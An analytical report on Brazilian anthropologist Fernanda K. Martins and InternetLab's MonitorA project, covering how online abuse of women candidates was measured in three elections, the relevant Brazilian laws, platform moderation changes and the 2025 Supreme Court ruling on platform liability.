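# Fernanda K. Martins on online gender violence, platform regulation and AI in Brazil

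## Who Fernanda K. Martins is and what she works on

Fernanda K. Martins is a Brazilian anthropologist who studies online violence against women, especially those who run for office, and argues for public rules on social media companies. Much of her work dates from her years at InternetLab, a research centre on law and technology in São Paulo, where she helped design MonitorA, a project that tracks online abuse of candidates in Brazilian elections. She has since left InternetLab. *Fernanda Martins*, Vital Voices' profile of her as a 2025 fellow, and *Fernanda K. Martins*, her speaker page on Sessionize, both list her as director of advocacy and strategy at Fundación Multitudes in Chile.

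Her new employer works on related issues. According to Global Network Initiative's *Fundación Multitudes*, the foundation was founded in 2014, tries to strengthen citizen participation and government transparency across Latin America, and works on subjects including online disinformation about gender.

Martins is easy to confuse with Fernanda Campagnucci, InternetLab's executive director, who trained as a journalist and ran Open Knowledge Brazil until 2024, according to Skoll Foundation's *Fernanda Campagnucci*. The Brazilian president appointed Campagnucci, not Martins, to an advisory council in August 2025, as Costa (2025) reported in *Executive Director of InternetLab Joins Brazilian President’s Advisory Council*. Old biographies add to the confusion. For example, Inter-American Dialogue's *Fernanda Martins* still lists Martins as InternetLab's research director.

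### Training and career

Martins has a bachelor's degree in social sciences and a master's in social anthropology from the University of São Paulo (USP), and a doctorate in social sciences from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp). She publishes academic work under her full name, Fernanda Kalianny Martins Sousa. Her master's dissertation, *A filha da Dona Lecy* (Sousa, 2016), traced the life of Leci Brandão, a samba composer who became a state legislator, and she later published a book on Brandão under the same title. She was already a doctoral student at Unicamp when she published *Nesse meu Brasil todo mundo bate tambor* (Sousa, 2016), an article about one of Brandão's concerts. She was still a doctoral student when she spoke at a national forum on internet policy in 2022, but the Inter-American Dialogue biography from her InternetLab years lists the doctorate, so she finished it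 between the two. She has also worked as a consultant for UNICEF and Plan International and taught courses on racial and gender inequality.

At InternetLab she first coordinated the Inequalities and Identities research area, which covers gender, race and sexuality online. In 2022 she became deputy director, according to InternetLab's annual report for that year (InternetLab, 2024), and her colleague Clarice Tavares took over the area. Martins later became Director of Research and Development. *Fernanda Kalianny Martins Sousa*, her entry in the online library of FAPESP, São Paulo's state research funder, lists three years in that directorship, which would put her departure in late 2024 or in 2025. That timing is consistent with a later interview, Fundação Tide Setubal's *É importante a filantropia identificar a pesquisa sobre as big techs*, whose introduction describes her as a former InternetLab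 director and mentions Meta's decision, announced in January 2025, to end fact-checking in the United States.

### Social markers of difference

Martins brought the idea of "social markers of difference" from anthropology into internet research. A marker is a category by which a society sorts and ranks people, such as gender, race, class, age or sexuality. Anthropologists who use the term hold that the markers act together and shape one another. On this view, a researcher cannot learn what happens to a Black woman by measuring the effects of being Black and being a woman separately and adding them up, because what "woman" means to the people around her depends on her colour, money and age. Martins's biographies also call this approach "intersectionality", the better-known term.

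Brandão's life illustrates the method. She was born in Rio de Janeiro in 1944 to a family of modest means. Sousa recounts that she was one of very few Black pupils at her traditional secondary school and saw herself as racially and socially different from her classmates. After her father died in the 1960s, she struggled to find a job and named racism as one reason. She then applied to join the composers' wing of Mangueira, one of Rio's samba schools. Its roughly forty members, all men, told her to serve a trial period first, attending rehearsals and writing sambas. In 1972 she paraded with them as the first woman they had admitted. A record company ended her contract in 1981 because it found her songs too critical. In 2010 she became the second Black woman to win a seat in São Paulo's state assembly.

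Sousa drew on three years of interviews, on the lyrics and on political speeches, and compared Brandão with other Black Brazilians who had risen socially. A biography about gender alone would start with Mangueira and say little about the school or the job hunt. Sousa concluded that Brandão had never given up her social origins. Brandão moved steadily from the place she came from to more central places, where most people belonged to other classes, and so lived on a kind of border. One life cannot show how common this pattern is, and the dissertation presents Brandão as an exception. Its value for the later work on elections is the habit of asking which marker matters, for whom, and in what setting.

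At the 2022 forum, Martins described what MonitorA had found in the 2020 municipal elections, according to a session summary in NIC.br's *Relatório FIB 12 (2022)* (2022). Users attacked women for being women, whatever their politics, while they mostly called men bad managers or ideologically wrong. Trans, Black, gay and elderly men were an exception, because users also targeted those characteristics when judging or insulting them. The researchers had considered region, sexuality, gender identity and ideology when choosing candidates, which let them see an exception that a study comparing only women with men could have missed.

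Because of that exception, "misogyny" does not describe all of this abuse. The abuse Martins reported looks more like a general practice of telling some people that they do not belong in politics because of who they are, with women as the most regular target. Counting insults per candidate is also a poor measure, since two men may receive the same number when only one of them is insulted over his race. The summary supports this pattern but gives no figures for the groups of men, so it does not show how large the pattern is.

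### InternetLab, its money and its access to lawmakers

InternetLab describes itself as an independent think tank on human rights and digital technologies, and has operated as a non-profit since 2014. Its staff do social and legal research and try to get it used. In 2022 they worked in five areas, from privacy and surveillance to copyright, and ended the year with a team of twenty.

InternetLab's money comes mostly from foundations. In its report on 2020, InternetLab (2022) put the share from foundations and other non-profits at 70.5%, from development agencies at 9.8% and from companies at 19.7%. For 2022 it reported shares of 66.71%, 21.75% and 11.54%, respectively. Ford is a large and steady donor, and some of its money directly supports work on Martins's subject. Ford Foundation's *General support for research and advocacy on disinformation*, a grant of $353,000 between 2021 and 2023,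 was for work that included the growing vulnerability of women and under-represented groups online. A newer grant, Ford Foundation's *General support for advancing digital rights with a social justice perspective*, is worth $800,000 and runs from November 2024 to October 2028.

Companies provide a small share of InternetLab's funding, but that share matters because some of them own platforms it studies. In 2022 Google's Brazilian arm gave general support, and Meta, Twitter and WhatsApp paid for projects. That year MonitorA was collecting abuse from Twitter, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, so InternetLab was taking money from the owners of all four. Its funding policy forbids money that would favour private interests over the public interest, and an audit committee from outside the association's membership must help vet large grants. This is a reasonable safeguard, though an internal one.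 By 2025 InternetLab listed Google, Meta and TikTok as former funders, while WhatsApp, which Meta owns, was still paying for projects.

InternetLab reaches lawmakers most regularly through its membership of Coalizão Direitos na Rede ("Rights on the Network Coalition"), which had more than forty member organisations in 2020. In 2022 InternetLab's staff joined the coalition's weekly meetings on platform regulation, where members planned their approach to Congress and the higher courts and prepared opinions on the platform bill then before Congress. InternetLab also took part in the Senate's commission of legal experts on artificial intelligence, and it answers public consultations, including one on the national AI strategy in 2020. João Brant, a member of InternetLab's general assembly, left at the end of 2022 for a post in the federal executive.

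All this is evidence of access, which is easier to document than influence. There is clearer evidence of influence in a case about gender identity and nudity before Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. In 2022 InternetLab and Lux Ferreira, an anthropologist and trans activist, sent the Board a submission arguing that moderation rules should take account of the history of the trans movement. The Board cited the submission in its decision and held that Meta's rules must not presume that trans and non-binary bodies are sexual.

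InternetLab often speaks as an institution, so its positions are easier to find than Martins's own. The Tide Setubal interview gives her answers at length and in her own words. The forum summary is a paraphrase by a rapporteur from another organisation, so it is a better guide to the substance of what she said than to her wording. Reports that she co-wrote or supervised are less direct evidence of her views, because her share of any given sentence is unknown. So are texts like the letter that opens the 2022 annual report, which she signed with three other directors. Coalition statements are less direct still. Explanations of InternetLab's work also need to be credited to the right person, since it was Tavares, as head of the area, who explained in the 2022 annual report why MonitorA had begun to separate insults from attacks.

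### The law on platforms and on political violence

Two Brazilian laws form the legal background to the work. The older is the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, the country's basic statute on rights and duties online. Its article 19 originally made a platform liable for harm caused by a user's post only if the platform had disobeyed a court order to remove it. If a candidate reported a degrading post about herself, the company could remove it under its own rules, but it could also refuse without legal risk, and she then had to ask a judge to order its removal. Lawmakers chose this design to protect free expression, since a company that fears lawsuits will delete lawful posts to be safe. They made an exception for private nude or sexual images published without consent, which a platform had to act on once the victim notified it. The Supreme Court narrowed the general rule in June 2025.

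Law 14.192/2021 deals with the people who commit the abuse. It defines political violence against women as any act, conduct or omission meant to prevent, hinder or restrict women's political rights. It also made it a crime to harass, constrain, humiliate, persecute or threaten a woman candidate or officeholder, by any means, using contempt or discrimination based on her sex, colour, race or ethnicity, in order to impede her campaign or her mandate. The penalty is one to four years in prison and a fine, and rises by a third if the victim is pregnant, over sixty or disabled. "By any means" includes social media. Purpose is harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show that the accused wanted to obstruct the woman's political work, and one sneering comment among thousands may not be enough.

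Silvana Batini, a federal prosecutor who had handled electoral cases in Rio de Janeiro, was on the 2022 panel with Martins. She called the law a limited answer to what had been a "normative desert". According to NIC.br, she objected that it prioritizes sex over gender, which leaves out targets who do not fit the category of women, and that it includes no sanctions or fines for campaign advertising that attacks women.

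Martins noted that no Brazilian law treated misogyny as a crime in itself, but argued that making it one would not solve the problem, because criminal law cannot undo something so built into social relations. She also said that judges did not use the idea of hate speech against women. In 2020, InternetLab researchers surveyed state court decisions from every region of the country and also found that the courts had not adopted "hate speech" as a concept in cases of misogyny. Brazilian case law therefore offered few categories for classifying online abuse of women.

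The 2021 law punishes individual offenders, and the Marco Civil, as first written, let platforms wait for a court order before acting. Neither was designed for abuse made up of thousands of small attacks. Two bills would put more duties on companies. PL 2630/2020, often called the "fake news bill", covers the duties and transparency of digital platforms. PL 2338/2023 would regulate artificial intelligence, with duties that depend on how risky a system is.

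## How MonitorA measures online violence against women candidates

InternetLab runs MonitorA with AzMina, a Brazilian non-profit that publishes a digital magazine and campaigns on violence against women. The project has covered the 2020 and 2024 municipal elections and the 2022 general election. Each time, the researchers collected what users wrote to or about certain candidates, searched it using a lexicon of potentially offensive terms, and read some of the matches to decide which were abusive.

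Martins worked on all three editions of *MonitorA*. The report on 2020 lists her among the eight people who did the research and writing (Gomes, Libório and colleagues, 2021), and the report on 2022 gives her the same credit (Araújo, Libório and colleagues, 2023). The report on 2024 names her as supervisor and as one of four people who designed the method (Araújo, Branco and colleagues, 2025). She is not among that edition's writers, so its method is better evidence of her thinking than its wording.

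| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 175, women and men | 174 women, 24 men | 148 women, 25 men (planned) |
| Main platforms | Twitter, Instagram, YouTube | Twitter, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube | YouTube, with smaller studies of Telegram and Bluesky |
| Posts and comments collected | about 2.29 million | about 2.82 million | about 1.39 million |
| Of these, from YouTube | 50,361 | 167,095 | nearly all |

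The first edition of MonitorA was meant to show that online violence against women candidates existed. By 2022 the researchers considered that settled and wanted to work out which hostile posts counted as violence, so they began to separate insults from attacks, which they considered more serious. They also hired Lux Ferreira to study TikTok. Ferreira found fewer insults there than on Twitter, apparently because TikTok tends to show people videos they already agree with.

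### The 2024 procedure

The 2024 team started with a list of every woman running for mayor or deputy mayor in the state capitals and in at least two metropolitan cities per state. It added three women per state who were running for city councils, choosing them for variety in race, sexuality, age and ideology. It also added 25 men as a control group.

In earlier editions, the researchers followed candidates' own profiles. This no longer worked well because few women candidates posted regularly on YouTube, and those who did mostly heard from supporters. Televised debates drew far larger audiences, so the team monitored 108 YouTube channels, including broadcasters' channels, and collected comments and live chat from debates with at least one woman running for mayor. The first-round data covered six state capitals and 25 other municipalities.

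The switch to debates changed what MonitorA measures. People who comment on a candidate's own page usually address her, while debate commenters mostly talk to other viewers about everyone on stage. But debates make it easier to compare women with men, since both face the same audience at the same time.

The team also rebuilt the lexicon. Earlier versions had drawn on theory and the researchers' experience. For 2024, Carolina González, a sociologist with a doctorate in language studies, started from what users were writing. She began with 5,569 YouTube comments and 1,986 Telegram messages, then added comments on debates held on 8 August. She analysed them with AntConc, a free program that counts words and shows which other words appear near them. After she compared the results with the old lists and examined the 5,000 most frequent terms, the lexicon grew from 183 entries to 256.

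Neighbouring words mattered because users repeatedly put harmless words such as "mulher" (woman) in phrases meant to demean. The new lexicon therefore includes expressions as well as single words, and marks many entries as dependent on context. "Adolescente" (teenager), for example, is suspect after "looks like a". The lexicon leaves out emojis and memes. Some of its vocabulary apparently came from the first debates the team analysed, so it probably caught more in those debates than in later ones.

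Six Black women then read the comments that contained listed terms and decided whether each one was offensive and, if so, whether it was an insult or an attack. They gave each attack a category such as misogyny, racism, ageism, fatphobia or transphobia. To agree on standards, they coded the first 100 posts together and wrote a guide, which they kept revising. Araújo, Branco and colleagues acknowledge that other coders might have reached different results. Their methods chapter does not include how often two coders independently chose the same label, which would help readers judge how different those results might be.

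### Telegram and Bluesky

For Telegram, the team used a database at LABHDUFBA, a digital humanities laboratory at the Federal University of Bahia. The database holds messages from more than 2,500 groups and channels, most of them right-wing or far-right. The laboratory found 5,748 text messages from the campaign period and used the lexicon and its own search terms to pick out 574 that were offensive to women candidates. It processed these with the AI models Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and researchers interpreted the content. Most of the abuse targeted Tabata Amaral, who was running for mayor of São Paulo (220 messages), and Maria do Rosário in Porto Alegre (155).

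The other 5,174 messages, about nine times as many, were about men, but this count doesn't measure abuse, because 3,757 of them were about Pablo Marçal, a right-wing candidate in São Paulo, and most of those promoted him. The laboratory still concluded that users had sent more offensive messages about men than about women, though the ones about men dealt more with parties, alliances and alleged corruption. It had chosen the chats to follow national politics, so they offered little information about local candidates.

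The team added Bluesky late, after the Supreme Court suspended X, formerly Twitter, throughout Brazil on 30 August 2024 and many users moved to Bluesky, which gives researchers open access to its data. The team analysed 1,206 comments containing listed terms. It reported that 27% were attacks on women and 15% were attacks on men, but that only 33.2% of the sample was offensive. Those figures cannot all be shares of the same total, so the Bluesky results are weak evidence of how common abuse was. The researchers also found abuse from left-wing accounts, some of it against left-wing women.

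### How much of the debate was abusive?

MonitorA collected roughly 1,394,000 comments in 2024, of which 136,342, or about 9.8%, contained a listed term. This percentage is not a rate of violence, because listed words also appear in comments that abuse no one, such as one calling a proposal a joke ("piada"). The list can also miss cruel comments that use sarcasm or a new nickname.

The filter let through many harmless comments. In the first of three samples, drawn from debates on the television network Band in six capitals, the coders judged 1,680 of 4,759 comments (35.3%) offensive. Insults made up 24.3% of the sample and attacks 11%. If the same proportions held for everything the filter caught, about 3.5% of all the comments collected would be offensive and about 1% would be attacks. This estimate is rough, because the sample came from particular debates and the calculation ignores abuse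 that the lexicon missed.

A study of social media mentions of 79 women federal deputies and 12 women senators offers a rough check on these figures. It found some kind of violence in one in ten mentions, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. Abdala (2023), apparently writing about the same study, reported 4.7% for Instagram, 4.4% for Facebook and 2.9% for YouTube. The resemblance between "one in ten" and MonitorA's 9.8% is a coincidence, because the 9.8% covers only comments with listed words. The 2.9% is a better comparison for the rough 3.5%, although the two projects studied different women and used different definitions.

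### Did women receive more than their share?

According to a 2024 headline listed on InternetLab's project page, *MonitorA*, women were 15% of second-round candidates but received 68.2% of the offensive comments during debates. The second figure comes from the third sample, which had 6,673 comments, and is the share of comments coders judged offensive that were about women. Another 31.7% were about men.

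The comparison is misleading because the 15% describes a different group of candidates. It seems to cover run-offs across the country, whereas the team's rule was to study debates that included a woman. A run-off has two candidates, so women made up at least half of the participants in those debates. Congresso em Foco's *Só sete capitais têm mulheres na disputa deste domingo*, a news report from the eve of the vote, counted seven capitals with women in the run-off, including Campo Grande, where both candidates were women. Women were therefore eight of the 14 candidates in those races, or 57%. The 68.2% figure is moderately above that baseline, far less than the more than fourfold difference in the headline.

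The 15% figure does not match even the count across all capitals. Congresso em Foco's *Eleições 2024* (2024) reports that 15 capitals held run-offs, so women would be eight of 30 candidates, or 27%.

It is also unclear which debates the third sample covered. The published list of second-round cities repeats the six capitals from the first round and omits Campo Grande, although the text discusses that city's race as a notable case from the sample. Congresso em Foco's seven capitals with a woman in the run-off include three that are not on the list, so at least two of the six listed capitals had only men in the run-off. If the coders did read comments on all-male debates, women's share of the candidates was lower and the excess was larger.

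In the first sample, women were eight of the 18 candidates (44.4%) and received 51.1% of the offensive comments. The gap was much larger in some cities, with women receiving 91.7% of the offensive comments in Belo Horizonte, 91.3% in Natal and 85.9% in Porto Alegre. In São Paulo, Amaral alone received almost half of the abuse aimed at five candidates. The second sample, from 25 smaller cities, is harder to use because women received 44% of the insults and attacks and men 23.6%, which leaves about a third unexplained.

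The 2024 data support the claim that women received more abuse than men in these debates, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the city and the candidate.

### What users attacked

The evidence on the kind of abuse is stronger, because similar patterns appeared in three elections and on different platforms. In 2020 users attacked women candidates' bodies, intelligence and morals, and by the second round they were also attacking the women's supporters. Comments about Benedita da Silva, a Black candidate, compared her to an animal, denied her racial identity and treated blackness as ugliness.

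The reports also name men who were attacked as members of another marginalised group, the exception Martins described at the 2022 forum. In 2020 users attacked Eduardo Suplicy over his age and William de Lucca for being gay. In 2022 they mocked Kim Kataguiri's Japanese descent and used racist language to argue that Fernando Holiday's politics were wrong for a Black man. Araújo, Libório and colleagues concluded that none of the men they analysed had been attacked for being men. This usefully describes particular cases, but that edition covered only 24 men, too few to show how often men in general face such abuse.

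In 2024, users attacked both women and men candidates over their age. They told Telma de Souza, who was 80 and running for mayor of Santos, to go and rest, and called Amaral a little girl although she was ten years over the minimum age for the job. Ageism was the largest category of attack on men in the third sample, at 34%, followed by attempts to make them seem inferior (24.3%) and homophobia (23.1%). For women, the main categories were inferiority (36.2%) and misogyny (36.1%).

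Abuse of trans candidates appeared in every edition. In 2020 users denied the gender identity of Erika Hilton and Thammy Miranda. In 2022 the team followed 11 of the 78 trans candidates. In 2024 it counted 69 offensive comments on a mayoral debate in Belo Horizonte, most of them about Duda Salabert, a trans woman. Users called her a man, citing her daughter and her marriage to a woman as proof, and commented on her voice and clothes. Araújo, Branco and colleagues put her share of the comments at 84.6%, but no whole number of comments out of 69 gives that percentage, and elsewhere they use the same figure for the share of attacks directed at her gender identity.

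An independent study by Costa, Matos and Oliveira supports the broader finding. They analysed YouTube comments on the Band debate of 8 August and identified 66 offensive ones about Salabert, with recurring transphobia, misogyny and attempts to deny her legitimacy as a politician. They used content analysis and a theory of microaggressions, and still reached a count and description similar to MonitorA's. The agreement covers one candidate and one debate, so it does little to confirm MonitorA's national comparisons.

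### How the researchers lost their data

The earlier editions depended on APIs, the interfaces through which platforms let outside programs collect data. From 2023, X charged high prices for even very limited access. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to study Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a Content Library for people attached to research institutions. The MonitorA team could not access the library. TikTok offered its API only to researchers in the United States and Europe, while YouTube's remained open.

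YouTube, the main source in 2024, had supplied only about 2% of the material in 2020 and 6% in 2022. The team says it can no longer compare results across editions. A rise or fall in the results between 2022 and 2024 could reflect a change in abuse, or just the move from candidates' profiles on Twitter to viewers' comments on debates. Better terms from X would have solved only part of the problem, since the court suspended the platform during the campaign.

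The change also largely excluded council candidates, who hardly used YouTube or Bluesky and did not appear in the mayoral debates. Most Black candidates were running for councils, so the team could not study racist abuse in any depth. It could not compare regions properly either, because debates in the North of Brazil attracted few viewers and comments. Araújo, Branco and colleagues say that a lack of data does not mean there were no attacks.

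These gaps are serious for a project built on the idea that gender, race and class act together. In 2020 the researchers could examine how users attacked Benedita da Silva as a Black woman. In 2024 they had a better lexicon and more experience, but much less material for that kind of analysis. The lexicon was also limited, since González found few terms that combined race and gender in a body of comments dominated by white, male candidates. Some of the same researchers have worked on the subject elsewhere. *Regime de ameaça* (Paulino, Araújo et al., 2025), a study of online political violence involving gender and race, lists AzMina and InternetLab as partners.

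### What happened in court

After Law 14.192/2021 made political violence against women a crime, MonitorA began following how the courts applied the law. In 2022, lawyers led by Samara Castro did this work. AzMina and InternetLab (2023) describe cases of harassment and threats against candidates and officeholders, and complaints prosecutors were still investigating. The lawyers judged the legislation insufficient.

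Ana Claudia Santano, a law professor, repeated the exercise in 2024. She searched the electronic records of the electoral courts between September and November and found 82 cases. In 47 of them the victims were mayors or mayoral candidates, and in 33 they were council members or council candidates. One case involved both a mayoral and a council candidate, and another involved a supporter who was not a candidate. By the report's classification, 31 of the 82 had an online element. None expressly mentioned transphobia or the victim's gender identity, despite the abuse MonitorA had found on YouTube.

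Santano counted filings and did not examine whether the complaints were justified or how the courts decided them. She also could not see sealed cases. Her figures therefore measure how often people turned to the courts, which depended partly on local institutions. Paraná, where prosecutors were active, had the most cases, with ten. Bahia had nine, and more of the complaints there came directly from victims. São Paulo had only five, and many victims there first went to the state police, although the federal police are responsible for these crimes.

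Santano's four interviews with officials and specialists help explain why women might not complain. A candidate who complains risks looking weak, and one interviewee described a victim who lost her seat by fewer than 250 votes after some supporters came to see her as fragile. Several interviewees said that police, prosecutors and judges sometimes also think women who enter politics should put up with the violence. Criminal cases are also slow, and one interviewee estimated that a case might take four or five years, by which time the next election has arrived.

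The law also does not protect women before they formally register as candidates, and it provides no protective measures while a case is under way. One interviewee pointed out that a man accused under this law can reach an agreement to avoid prosecution, while someone accused of the general crime of political violence, which also protects men, cannot. Others blamed poor knowledge of the law, and eight of the 82 filings described gender-based political violence without citing the relevant crime. Perlin (2026) studied news coverage of the 2020 and 2024 elections and also found that people often fail to recognise symbolic and psychological violence as an electoral crime.

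### The 2026 election

It is unclear whether MonitorA covered the October 2026 general election. InternetLab's project page lists publications only for the three earlier elections. AzMina's *Contra a desinformação de gênero e raça nas eleições* (2026) announced a coalition of eight organisations against disinformation and political violence, which included AzMina but not InternetLab.

Two human rights groups, Terra de Direitos and Justiça Global, recorded 134 cases of political violence during the campaign up to the first round, and women were victims in 70 of them, according to Crítica's *Com alta da violência política no Brasil, mulheres são maiores vítimas* (2026). Women were victims in 60 (58.8%) of the 102 cases aimed only at candidates, although they made up about a third of those running. This count cannot continue MonitorA's series because it covers individual incidents of all kinds,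 71 of which took place in the streets.

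## Which posts should come down and who should set the rules

The MonitorA researchers wanted platforms to protect women candidates without silencing voters who were angry with them. In their report on the 2022 election, Araújo, Libório and colleagues proposed that platforms should remove attacks, but not necessarily insults. Martins was one of 15 co-authors, so the proposal was not hers alone.

### Insults and attacks

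In this scheme, an insult is hostile, disrespectful language that is harsher than criticism but not an attack. The researchers found that users insulted candidates in similar terms regardless of the candidates' gender, race, religion or sexuality. An attack is an attempt to portray a candidate as inferior, often with words long used against a marginalised group. The category covers threats, sexual harassment, comparisons with animals, claims that a candidate is too stupid for politics, racism, misogyny and transphobia.

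The researchers class "ladra" (thief) as an insult. A voter may use it to complain about suspected corruption, and they wanted voters to be free to hold politicians to account. "Comunista" alone would be neither an insult nor an attack, but they class "puta comunista" (communist whore) as an attack because it joins the political label to a misogynist slur. They treat "conservadora vagabunda" (conservative slut) the same way, so the test protects women on the left and the right. They argue that attacks humiliate women in public, change how other people see them and discourage them from staying in politics.

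The test is less convincing for some of the forty or so other terms they classified. They count "lixo" (trash) as an attack but "merda" (shit) as an insult. They also count "abortista", a hostile word for someone who supports abortion, as an attack on political ideology. But politicians legislate on abortion, and a voter may use the word to object to a candidate's position. Deleting that voter's post would restrict the kind of criticism the test is meant to protect.

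Araújo, Libório and colleagues acknowledge that context can change a classification, and they discussed doubtful comments as a group. That works for nine people reading a sample, but a company checking millions of posts needs a rule that moderators who never meet will apply the same way. The finding that users insult everyone alike is also tentative, because this edition followed so few men.

### Which people the test covers

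The test applies only to people who are active in politics. The researchers give the example of a popular mayoral candidate whose wife sometimes accompanies him but never speaks and keeps her social media accounts private. The test does not cover her because she has no public conduct for voters to criticise. It would cover a candidate's wife who campaigned actively through her own accounts.

The team had trouble deciding how to judge comments about Janja Lula da Silva and Michelle Bolsonaro, whose husbands were the main presidential candidates in 2022. At first it decided not to apply the standard it used for candidates. Some months later it changed its mind, because both women had campaigned actively and held rallies on their own. Calling either of them a thief therefore counted as an insult.

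Twitter and TikTok already allowed harsher comments about public figures than about other people. The researchers objected that such policies put politicians in the same group as singers and footballers, who have no comparable duties to the public. They also asked what it implies about trans people in general if a platform lets users abuse a trans candidate more than other trans women. Under their own test, politicians must also tolerate more than private citizens, but only more insults.

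### Moral accusations and floods of insults

Some common abuse did not fit either category well. Users called women candidates "drogada" (drug addict), "maconheira" (pothead) and "imoral". These words do not single out a marginalised group, so the team first thought posts using them should stay up. It then considered how much the damage depends on the target. A woman running in a small inland town may lose far more from being called a drug addict than a progressive man in a big city loses from being called a pothead. The researchers thought platforms could remove some of these comments under their bullying rules, but left the general question open. They also list "ladra", their standard example of an insult, as a moral offence, so even that word is a borderline case.

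The volume of posts is a harder problem for a test based on wording. Araújo, Libório and colleagues admit that thousands of insults may do more than one attack to drive a woman out of politics. If platforms should remove posts because of the harm they do, such a test will sometimes leave up the more harmful ones.

They answered that platforms should watch candidates' accounts for waves of abuse that differ from the usual daily pattern, then check whether each wave is legitimate criticism or a mass attack that should come down. But platforms cannot tell which it is from volume alone. If a newspaper reports that a mayor took bribes, thousands of people may call her a thief within an hour without any coordination. To distinguish this from an organised campaign, a platform would need other evidence, such as identical wording or groups of newly created accounts.

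The researchers also recommended measures that do not require deletion, such as letting candidates filter unwanted words from their profiles. In the report on 2024, Araújo, Branco and colleagues asked platforms to give campaigns tools to view, block and report abuse, because many posts that are acceptable individually can together harm a candidacy. This approach suits insults better than mass removal does, since candidates can avoid much of the abuse while voters keep their right to speak. It does less to limit the effect on other voters, who may still see the comments.

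### Martins on trusting the companies

All these proposals depend on companies being willing to adopt them. In her 2025 interview with Fundação Tide Setubal, Martins explained why she no longer thought it safe to assume they would be.

She saw some value in what the companies had done earlier. She said their terms of use were supposed to apply everywhere, whether in the United States, Brazil or Kenya, and in some countries recognised the rights of marginalised groups more fully than local law did. A Brazilian woman could therefore sometimes get more help from a company's rules than from a court. She also said that the idea of hate speech gained strength in Brazil around 2010, as the platforms grew there, and that it took its meaning from their terms.

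Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 showed how fragile this was. He fired content moderators and changed the company's view of free expression. Martins concluded that who owns a company is no reason to rely on it, since the owner can change. Meta and Google then changed course even without a change of owner. She said moving to another platform solves only part of the problem, especially now that people also depend on these services for work and study.

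Martins doubted that either self-regulation or regulation by the state alone would work. She wanted civil society and academia to help check how regulation works in practice, and called for stronger coalitions that also included human rights groups from outside the digital field. She compared the companies' retreat with what had happened in Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro. That comparison may explain why she would not simply hand the companies' power to a government, whose priorities can change after an election, as a company's can after a sale.

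She did not say who would choose the outside overseers she proposed, whether they could demand internal data, or whether they could impose penalties. Their independence would also need attention because platforms have funded some of the organisations likely to take part, including InternetLab.

### What Meta changed

Araújo, Branco and colleagues describe four changes that Meta announced in early 2025:

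- **Fact-checking.** Meta began replacing its outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write themselves. This change initially applied only in the United States.
- **Political content.** Meta had been showing users fewer posts about elections, politics and social issues since 2021. It reversed this and began recommending such posts again, tailored to each user.
- **Hate speech.** Meta dropped several restrictions on posts about immigration, gender and gender identity. Users may now, for example, attribute mental illness to people because of their gender or sexual orientation, and argue that some military, police and teaching jobs should be closed to one gender.
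- **Automated detection.** Meta limited its proactive use of AI to illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For violations it considers less serious, including gender violence, it now waits for a user to report the post.

The hate speech change conflicts with MonitorA's test. Under that test, calling a trans candidate mentally ill for being trans would be an attack, but Meta's rules now allow it. The detection change may matter more in practice, because it also affects posts that still break the rules. A candidate who receives hundreds of abusive comments during a campaign must now find and report them herself or have her staff do it.

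Meta called its announcement "More speech and fewer mistakes". Automated systems delete lawful posts, and this can easily happen, since most of the comments MonitorA's lexicon flagged in the first 2024 sample were harmless. But a company that searches less will also miss more abuse. Araújo, Branco and colleagues asked platforms to publish how often automated moderation wrongly removes a post and how often it misses one it should remove, which would help outsiders judge whether removing fewer lawful posts is worth missing more abuse.

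They also asked platforms to disclose how many moderators work in Portuguese and the average response time to reports, and to create a special reporting channel for candidates, with trained staff. Both the 2022 and 2024 reports recommend that platforms tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal. Several of these requests would protect both people who face abuse and people whose posts platforms delete. But companies could ignore all of these requests unless a law required them to comply.

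### The platform bill

PL 2630/2020 would have turned some of these requests into legal duties. The Senate passed it in June 2020 as a bill mainly about disinformation, fake accounts and mass messaging. That version would have required messaging services to keep records of who had forwarded widely shared messages. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition that includes InternetLab, opposed this because it meant storing data about the private conversations of people who weren't suspected of anything.

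Orlando Silva, the deputy responsible for the bill in the Chamber of Deputies, expanded it into a broader proposal for regulating platforms. The April 2023 version would have required large platforms to assess the risks their services created and to take care to prevent certain illegal content, including violence against women. They would also have had to publish transparency reports, explain removals, hear appeals and give researchers access to data. A platform could have been liable for harm caused by posts it was paid to promote.

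Silva had planned an independent body to supervise the companies, but dropped it after opponents called it a route to government censorship. The coalition had argued for an independent regulator, and without one it was unclear who would enforce the new duties. The bill also extended parliamentary immunity to social media. This was hard to reconcile with MonitorA's advice that platforms pay special attention to violent posts by politicians, because a single post to their large audiences can lead to widespread abuse.

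The Chamber voted to fast-track the bill on 25 April 2023, by 238 votes to 192. A week later Silva asked to postpone the final vote because he did not have a majority. Google had campaigned against the bill on its Brazilian home page, and many evangelical and right-wing deputies opposed it. In April 2024 Arthur Lira, then president of the Chamber, said that the text could not pass and that a working group would write another.

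InternetLab worked on the bill through the coalition, whose positions are not necessarily Martins's. She discussed regulation in the Tide Setubal interview but did not name the bill.

Critics feared that companies facing heavy fines would delete lawful posts to be safe. Supporters replied that users could appeal and that one mistaken decision would not bring a penalty, because the duty of care concerned a platform's overall conduct. This answers only part of the objection, since a company that regulators judge on its overall record still has a reason to delete doubtful posts, and a successful appeal may come after the election.

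Araújo, Branco and colleagues reply more broadly that free expression is not absolute under Brazil's constitution, and that tolerating hate speech leaves fewer voices in public debate because it drives marginalised people out. This is a good argument for some rule against attacks, but it does not show that companies or officials will apply the rule accurately. Even careful researchers can count ordinary political hostility as an attack, as the classification of "abortista" shows.

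### The Supreme Court's ruling

With Congress deadlocked, the Supreme Court changed the law itself. On 26 June 2025 it ruled by eight votes to three that article 19 of the Marco Civil was partly unconstitutional, according to SIPLA's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteudo de terceiros*. The article had made platforms' liability depend on a court order. One of the two cases concerned a teacher who had sued Google over a group created to insult her on Orkut, an early social network. Google argued that it owed her no compensation because it had deleted the group when a court ordered it to.

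The 2025 ruling set different rules for different kinds of content:

- For most crimes and other unlawful acts, a platform can be liable if someone notifies it and it leaves the post up.
- For crimes against honour, such as defamation, the court-order rule still applies, although a platform may remove the post sooner.
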